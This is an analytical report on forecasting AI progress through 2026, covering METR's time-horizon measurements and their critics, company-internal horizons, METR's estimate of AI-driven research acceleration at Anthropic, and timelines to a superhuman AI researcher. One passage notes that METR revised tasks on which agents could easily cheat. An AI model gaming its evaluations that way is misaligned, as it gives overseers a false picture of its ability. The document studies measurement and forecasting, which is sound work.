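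The recent acceleration is hard to reconcile with a fixed link between compute and time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* compares horizon growth of about tenfold a year since 2024 with historical compute growth of three- to fourfold a year. For Whitfill and colleagues' formula to fit these rates, the multiplier linking compute growth to horizon growth would have to have roughly doubled. With their estimate of ε, horizons would grow only about 2.9-fold a year even if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's figures.

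The post attributes this to companies using their compute better. They greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful answers or actions, to train reasoning models. Two years of 3.5-month doublings left horizons about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings would have. If companies gained that much without buying compute any faster than before, AI progress may depend less on compute than forecasters had thought.

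Compute could still limit these gains later. If a method starts with a tiny share of a developer's training compute, the amount it uses can grow much faster than the total, but only for a while. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and increases that amount 40-fold a year, while its total training compute grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning would use all of the training compute after two years, and the amount it uses could then grow only as fast as the total.

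According to Epoch AI, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace for only one or two years. Kokotajlo expected horizon growth to slow as a result, as did *METR Time Horizons*. Epoch AI found a steady rise in its capabilities index, with no such slowdown by September 2026.

Ord has argued that most of the recent gains came from inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a problem. *METR Time Horizons* accepts that, if he is right, progress will soon return to its earlier pace, because developers cannot keep multiplying the cost of every task.

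Whitfill and colleagues' calculation includes compute for training and experiments but not for inference. If a developer lets the same model reason for longer and it completes longer tasks, its measured horizon rises with no change in the compute in the calculation. To correct for this, forecasters would need separate figures for training, experiments and inference, but developers publish few of them.

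## Doubts about what the task-length measure shows, 2025 to 2026

Most of the forecasters who returned to compute still relied on METR's time horizons. By early 2026, the best AI agents could complete most of METR's longest tasks at least some of the time, and the measurements became much less precise. Several people reanalysed METR's data, and critics questioned whether the time a task takes people is a good guide to what AI can do. In November, figures from OpenAI and Google suggested that agents' horizons were far shorter on the companies' own research than on benchmarks.

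### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the record would be somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

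Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was by itself weak evidence of faster growth. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the horizon of about six and a half hours that the model would have had if horizons had kept doubling every six and a half months. Cotra gave more weight to the individual results. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Elsewhere, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler,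 which would take one person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually exact specifications, and Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of over 100 hours on work of that kind.

### Why the intervals widened

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, so it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. None of METR's tasks takes a person longer than 30 hours, and few take longer than eight. A model like Opus 4.6 fails so few of the long tasks that many different curves fit its results about equally well.

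METR had already tried to add longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, released in early 2026, which expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the rest. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but for Opus 4.6 it was 5.5 times.

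The new collection also changed the central estimates.

| Model | Horizon on the original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023.

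The recent doubling time therefore fell by about a fifth, even though the two collections share most of their tasks. This has a modest effect on forecasts. Going from 12 hours to a work month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or about 14 months at the old rate and 11 at the new one.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its graph and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra's January median and March guess were both above that limit, so METR needed longer tasks to check either one.

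### How the analysis moves the estimate

In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made every model's curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices in the calculation would change the results, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

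The shape of the curve matters because METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

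Another choice is whether to count the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Excluding them changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models, but lowers that of Opus 4.6 to seven hours and 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from four RE-Bench research problems on which Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time and Opus 4.5 half the time or less. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

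The task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed lengths, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be among them. To estimate the effect on the horizons, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Opus 4.6 this gave a horizon of seven hours and 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out a correction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

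| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | About 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The lowest figure is less than half the published one but still just inside the 95% interval. The difference between the two is 1.2 doublings, which amounts to about five months in a forecast that assumes four months per doubling. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis, since selecting different tasks could often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

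### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, and they reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. The simpler of their two formulas is:

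log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2 t)

As before, p is the probability of success and t is the time a task takes people. Each model has its own ability α, and all models share the slope β. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's formula f is a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian estimate its shape from the data, requiring only that it never falls. In their second formula, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty.

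They found that f is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For an AI agent, a 25-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult than a three-minute one. A small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon tenfold, from three minutes to 30, but the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger gain. The new formulas predicted success better than METR's did when tested on results left out of the fitting.

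The flat stretch may explain part of the acceleration that forecasters saw in 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, so the leading models crossed the flat stretch while growth seemed to speed up. But horizons then rose from one hour to 12 hours in the year to February 2026, doubling every 3.3 months, on a part of the curve where each doubling should be harder. So the curve's shape can't explain all of the fast growth. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

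They recommend publishing the conversion from time to difficulty with every set of horizons, especially when evaluators add longer tasks or apply the method to other fields. A forecaster could then see whether a doubling at 20 hours requires as much improvement as a doubling at two hours.

### Why the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons

METR treats the length of each task as known. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in these lengths and recalculated everything that depends on them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If the task lengths were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people differ in working speed, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

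ErnestScribbler also counted the human attempts that failed, which METR leaves out. Someone who gives up after five hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. Including these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own alternatives had lowered them.

An error that affects all tasks equally does not change the slope of the trend, but an error that grows with task length does, especially over short periods. Suppose METR's time estimates are accurate for short tasks but double the true figure for the longest ones. Going from one minute to 16 hours takes about ten doublings, so losing one makes the doubling time only 11% longer. But the rise from one hour to 12 in the year to February 2026 was 3.6 doublings. If the upper figure should be six hours, 2.6 doublings remain, and the doubling time becomes 4.6 months instead of 3.3.

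In his post for METR, Kwa credits this concern to his colleague Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that METR had timed people on few of its longer tasks and so might have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, which the available data cannot test. If METR assigned its strongest experts to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the real trend would be steeper than the measured one. The long-term doubling time is well supported, but most forecasts of AGI in the next few years depend on the recent doubling time.

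### Fourteen tasks in the range that mattered

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, objected mainly to the small number of tasks. The horizons of leading models rose from about one hour to four that year, and METR's original collection had only 14 tasks in that range. The critic thought it absurd to revise AGI timelines, research priorities or investment plans because of so few tasks.

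Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much a few tasks can matter. The model succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but on none of the six between two and four hours, and METR's curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking to prevent misuse. If so, Anthropic's safety policy lowered a figure that people read as a measure of general progress.

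Many of METR's task descriptions are public, so a company could also raise its score by buying training problems on the same subjects. The critic did not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Companies already had commercial reasons to train models on programming and machine learning, and OpenAI had announced that it was doing so. METR therefore measures progress in the areas where developers try hardest, and other abilities may improve more slowly.

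The critic was less convincing in suspecting that METR's curve produces an exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee fitted a much cruder curve in reply and still got an exponential trend. Another commenter estimated success separately around each task length, without assuming any overall curve, and got a similar trend with wider uncertainty intervals. The employee explained that the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, and that models' raw scores have risen at a fairly steady rate. Because of this spacing, a steady rise in scores becomes exponential growth in human time, a point close to Lewis's objection about units.

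Commenters also found that, without the tasks that take people only seconds, length explained about half of the variation in success between tasks, compared with 83% in the full collection. One of the METR paper's authors replied that this always happens when the range is narrower. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variation, however much it mattered in general. This is a fair defence of the long-term trend, but among tasks of a few hours, length alone is a much weaker guide to which ones an agent will fail.

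### Tasks that a program can grade

Kwa accepts much of the criticism that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might do within a year or two, which could favour the kinds of work where progress is fastest. A program scores each task, and developers can train their models on anything a program can score. Kwa thinks it would be hard for METR to avoid overestimating performance on real work, because its tasks would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training exercises. In a follow-up study, METR found that agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored automatically.

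He defended the paper by saying its purpose was to estimate the long-term growth rate, not the exact horizon of any model. He said he had no idea whether the true horizon for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

He also warns against assuming that a model with twice the horizon is twice as useful. A programmer working with the better model has to step in half as often, but each time has to understand about twice as much unfamiliar code and deal with more complicated failures. Commenting on the forum post, one of the paper's authors guessed that doubling the horizon might make work on tasks much longer than that horizon only about 1.2 times as fast. If that guess is right, the 12-fold increase in the year to February 2026, which is about 3.6 doublings, made such work only about 1.9 times as fast (1.2^3.6).

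### Whether length is the right kind of difficulty

Some critics reject measuring difficulty in human time at all. One commenter on the post gave the example of a calculator. Multiplying two numbers by hand takes longer the more digits they have, but a calculator multiplies them correctly whatever their length, as long as the answer fits. Human time would therefore be useless for predicting which problems the calculator fails. AI agents do fail more often on METR's longer tasks, but that relationship may not hold for other work or later systems.

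Another commenter argued that large projects grow through many small changes, some of which make things worse, rather than succeeding or failing as a single chain of steps. An agent could eventually build something of any size if its changes helped more than they hurt, but could build nothing if they did more damage than good. On this view, evaluators should compare how the same project goes with and without an agent. The argument is more persuasive for software that people can test and repair as they go than for work in which one unnoticed mistake can ruin the result.

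Cotra raised a related doubt, arguing that few projects are a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour long, because most consist of many shorter pieces. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But they can divide up a month of programming, and they nearly always divide up projects that take years of work. If long projects could always be split this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size, with some agents planning and handing out the work and others carrying it out.

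She doubted that it would fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work so neatly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. But she expected it to work for surprisingly many software projects, since agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do. One of her colleagues suggested measuring tasks by how long a large team would need, which would distinguish tasks that inherently take a long time from those that just involve a lot of work.

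METR's tasks involve no collaboration, and Kwa points out that a three-year horizon could mean either that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or that it can complete the whole project alone. The tasks can't be used to distinguish between these two abilities, which AI could reach years apart. This ambiguity matters for any forecast that extends the trend to a month or more.

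### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original collection. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

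METR chose some of the judgment tasks for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who design such tests professionally, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The difference probably comes from reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when a program can't check the result. Nobody can tell quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice, and Cotra used long training horizons in 2020 because of this kind of slow feedback.

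These results affect some milestones more than others. An automated coder in the AI Futures Model could have poor judgment as long as people choose the experiments, but the superhuman AI researcher that follows it needs excellent research taste. A trend measured on coding tasks gives little information about how long it will take to get from the coder to the researcher. Two tests on one occasion also don't show how fast judgment is improving. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that researchers needed to do much more work to understand them.

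### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives figures on how agents perform in its researchers' daily work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

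These figures are less impressive than OpenAI's earlier announcement, in September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because a system that completes some tasks of that length may still fail half of the ordinary ones that take a few hours.

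*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons that benchmarks imply with OpenAI's data and similar data from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon.

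Naam made a second comparison using the best model available anywhere on 1 September. Its estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, which he gives as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore have been about:

OpenAI: 26.7 × 60 / 133 ≈ 12 minutes

Google: 26.7 × 60 / 177 ≈ 9 minutes

The ratio of 33 is a fairer test of benchmarks than the ratio of 133, because it compares results for the same model. The ratio of 133 also includes any lead that another company has. Naam lists, among the objections to his argument, that Anthropic may be far ahead. He used little data from Anthropic because it has published less than OpenAI.

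Whether the ratio is growing matters more to forecasters. If it stays at 33, real research work lags behind the benchmarks by about five doublings, which is 20 months at four months per doubling and almost three years at seven. Forecasters could still use the trend by adding that delay. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, the lag will grow, and adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast.

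The record covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI had reported in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If the two-hour tasks they assigned in October were harder than those in June, the measured horizon would have grown more slowly than the agents' ability.

Naam's benchmark horizons are also partly extrapolated. A 50% horizon is typically about five times the 80% horizon, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally correspond to a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours. METR considered its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a formula that converts index scores into horizons can't be more reliable at those lengths than the measurements it is based on.

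METR and OpenAI may base their task lengths on people with different levels of familiarity with the project. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers in its small 2025 check. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, that difference alone could reduce the ratio of 33 to very roughly between two and seven. An employer would still have reason to prefer OpenAI's figures, because the agents have to compete with people who know the project.

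Naam also objects that researchers may ask agents for things that nobody could do, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to such requests. If 15% of requests at every length are impossible, agents have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.8 / 0.85). On METR's curve with a β of 0.86, the measured 80% horizon then falls to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If 19% are impossible, it falls to about a thirty-third, which would account for the entire gap between OpenAI's data and the benchmarks. If 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon, because agents would have to succeed on every other request.

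Excluding impossible requests changes the 50% horizon much less. If 19% of requests were impossible, the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would mean 57% on the possible ones (0.46 / 0.81), so OpenAI's 50% horizon would still be only a few hours. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% success, which would typically mean about 33 hours at 50%, roughly ten times OpenAI's figure. Naam is probably right that agents do much worse on real research than on benchmarks, but the thirtyfold figure depends on the choice of 80%.

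A tenfold gap is also within the range METR found between newcomers and maintainers. OpenAI could measure how much of the gap comes from familiarity with the project by having outside contractors attempt a sample of the same research tasks, as METR did with its own software. That would also show how many of the tasks nobody can complete.

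## Forecasting from research speed-up and pretraining loss, late 2026

By autumn 2026, leading models completed so many of METR's tasks that their time horizons were hard to measure, and forecasters began to rely more on two other quantities, AI R&D acceleration and pretraining loss. AI R&D acceleration is how much faster AI progress runs because AI systems do part of the research. Pretraining loss is how badly a base model (one that has completed only the first stage of training) predicts unseen text. In November, METR published an estimate of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic, and OpenAI published its own record of pretraining loss.

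### Anthropic's pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was near 1.3 times or 3 times.

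The main evidence they could publish came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest unreleased models. He thinks someone could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model, and otherwise kept the same pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos fitted well if the line was also 1.63 times as steep afterward. The distinction matters for forecasting because, unlike a one-time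 jump from a larger model, a steeper line adds to every later year.

| Analysis of the index | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Before adding the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 times after the jump |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

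METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The figure of two is also limited by the index it comes from, because most of the tests in that index have clear answers.

### The share due to AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

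Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind it. It also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help competing developers. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. That gives readers some reason to trust its judgment, though they cannot verify it. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to supply the missing material. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify.

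Anthropic's estimate had been close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

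### How much more research labour a doubling takes

If AI doubles the overall pace, it must speed up researchers by much more, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute. If the total doubles while compute keeps its old pace, algorithmic progress must supply all of the extra growth:

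(2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3 times the old pace

If algorithms previously supplied two thirds of the growth, the answer is 2.5. Cotra estimated about 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimated that about ten times as much labour was needed, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a gain of about 12-fold.

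The result depends heavily on the exponent on labour, which was about 0.2 in METR's simpler timelines model from earlier in the year, compared with Cotra's 0.5. With an exponent of 0.2, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take 2.5^5, or almost 100, times as much labour. Either labour matters more than METR's model assumed, or something else produced much of Anthropic's acceleration.

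Other evidence of researchers' productivity is indirect. In July, Kwa (2026), who built that model, analyzed Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, but AI-written code may well be longer.

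Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model extended Cotra's compute forecast, took the acceleration as evidence about compute bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without being limited by experimental compute, which rules out the strongest claims that labour is of little use without more chips. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. He moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which automated research would keep accelerating without more compute. Fast progress and capable AI researchers are enough to support shorter timelines, but an intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to make the next one faster, which one doubling does not establish.

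### A delayed gain from reinforcement learning

The acceleration may have a more ordinary cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compared each developer's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The industry's apparent speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models also began to improve roughly twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

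Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, about a year apart. Nobody credits OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may not have come from coding agents either, and could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

This reading fits METR's figure of 1.4 across all developers, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024, close to when OpenAI sped up, and so already includes OpenAI's gain. It also fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress stayed fast during 2026. OpenAI's models kept improving at their new pace after 2024, so a change in training can raise the pace for a long time without AI doing much of the research.

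METR's staff had seen Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used in each stage of training, and they still favoured AI as the main cause. That counts against nostalgebraist's view, but the staff's reasons are redacted. Future scores would be a better public test. Anthropic's pace should keep rising if AI is doing a growing share of the research, but stay at about twice the old one or fall back if reinforcement learning explains the change. Epoch AI adds that even the 2024 speed-up has several possible causes, because developers expanded reinforcement learning and inference compute within the same few months.

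### The AI Futures Project's forecasts of 10 November

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Dividing the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives the same answer:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

They judged this to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In forecasts they had made with the AI Futures Model less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a much smaller speed-up, between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

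The project then estimated when a company would have a superhuman AI researcher, the milestone that follows the automated coder in its model.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
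| Extend the growth in speed-up gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. For speed-up per index point, the date depends on when automation began. The December date is based on the assumption that employees report their speed-up accurately, and the July date on the assumption that there was no meaningful automation a year earlier. Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone.

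For the last row, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's structure and its ranges for uncertain inputs, but discarded every simulated history whose November 2026 speed-up did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining histories, AI usually had the research taste of an average human researcher by September, and more automation made progress faster still, so the median date was February 2027. The dates moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

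Filtering treats 1.7 as known, although METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 and its 80% was a guess. A forecaster who had trusted the earlier model should have needed strong evidence to believe the new figure. At a prior probability of 4%, the odds against a speed-up that large are 24 to 1, so METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it to make the odds even. The low prior could itself be the mistake, however, and the project was looking for what had gone wrong in its model.

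The six methods agree closely, but they are not independent. Most use figures from Anthropic, and nearly all assume that AI caused the recent acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, the filter selects the wrong histories and gives a date much too early. The extension of research taste would be less affected, because it assumes that AI will keep improving at the recent pace, whatever the cause.

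The members nevertheless all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo's settings had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The members also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's assessment, which measured one company's progress, as the biggest reason for the change, ahead of any new result on long tasks.

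### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Companies rarely publish these figures, because competitors can use them to judge how far ahead a company is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

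OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower loss by about 0.12, more than the total fall from 2022 to February 2026. Other fits give a speed-up of between four and ten times.

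The small amount of data leaves some doubt about the size of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact and that OpenAI acknowledged how little text it had held out. Mowshowitz also worries that the figures might not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If a newer model's tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so its loss per token looks worse than it should. That could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early line too flat. It would not explain the fall in 2026, because OpenAI introduced the new tokens with GPT-4o in 2024.

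A steeper fall in loss is surprising under the usual scaling laws. In the Chinchilla law, the part of the loss that a better model could remove shrinks by about 30% for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If that part starts at 0.50 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, it falls by 0.15 in the first year and by about 0.10 in the second, so steady growth produces a line that flattens. OpenAI's line steepened, so its effective compute must have grown faster in 2026 than before, unless the measurement is misleading.

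### A two-year pause in scaling

AI could have caused the break by speeding up OpenAI's research. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then succeeded. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, while outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply its researchers' accumulated improvements and then use its larger stock of chips in one or more bigger runs.

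The individual results support much of this. By Mowshowitz's reading, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to the level it had already reached, at greater expense, with GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2's loss was well below that level, and an unreleased model's was lower still.

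According to gw, the average rate across the slow years and the fast months is a better guide to the future than either rate alone. Loss fell by about 0.2 in a little over four years, or roughly 0.05 a year. That is more than twice the slow rate but only a third of the recent one. A forecaster who extended the recent trend would mistake the fast gains from a backlog of delayed improvements for a permanent rate.

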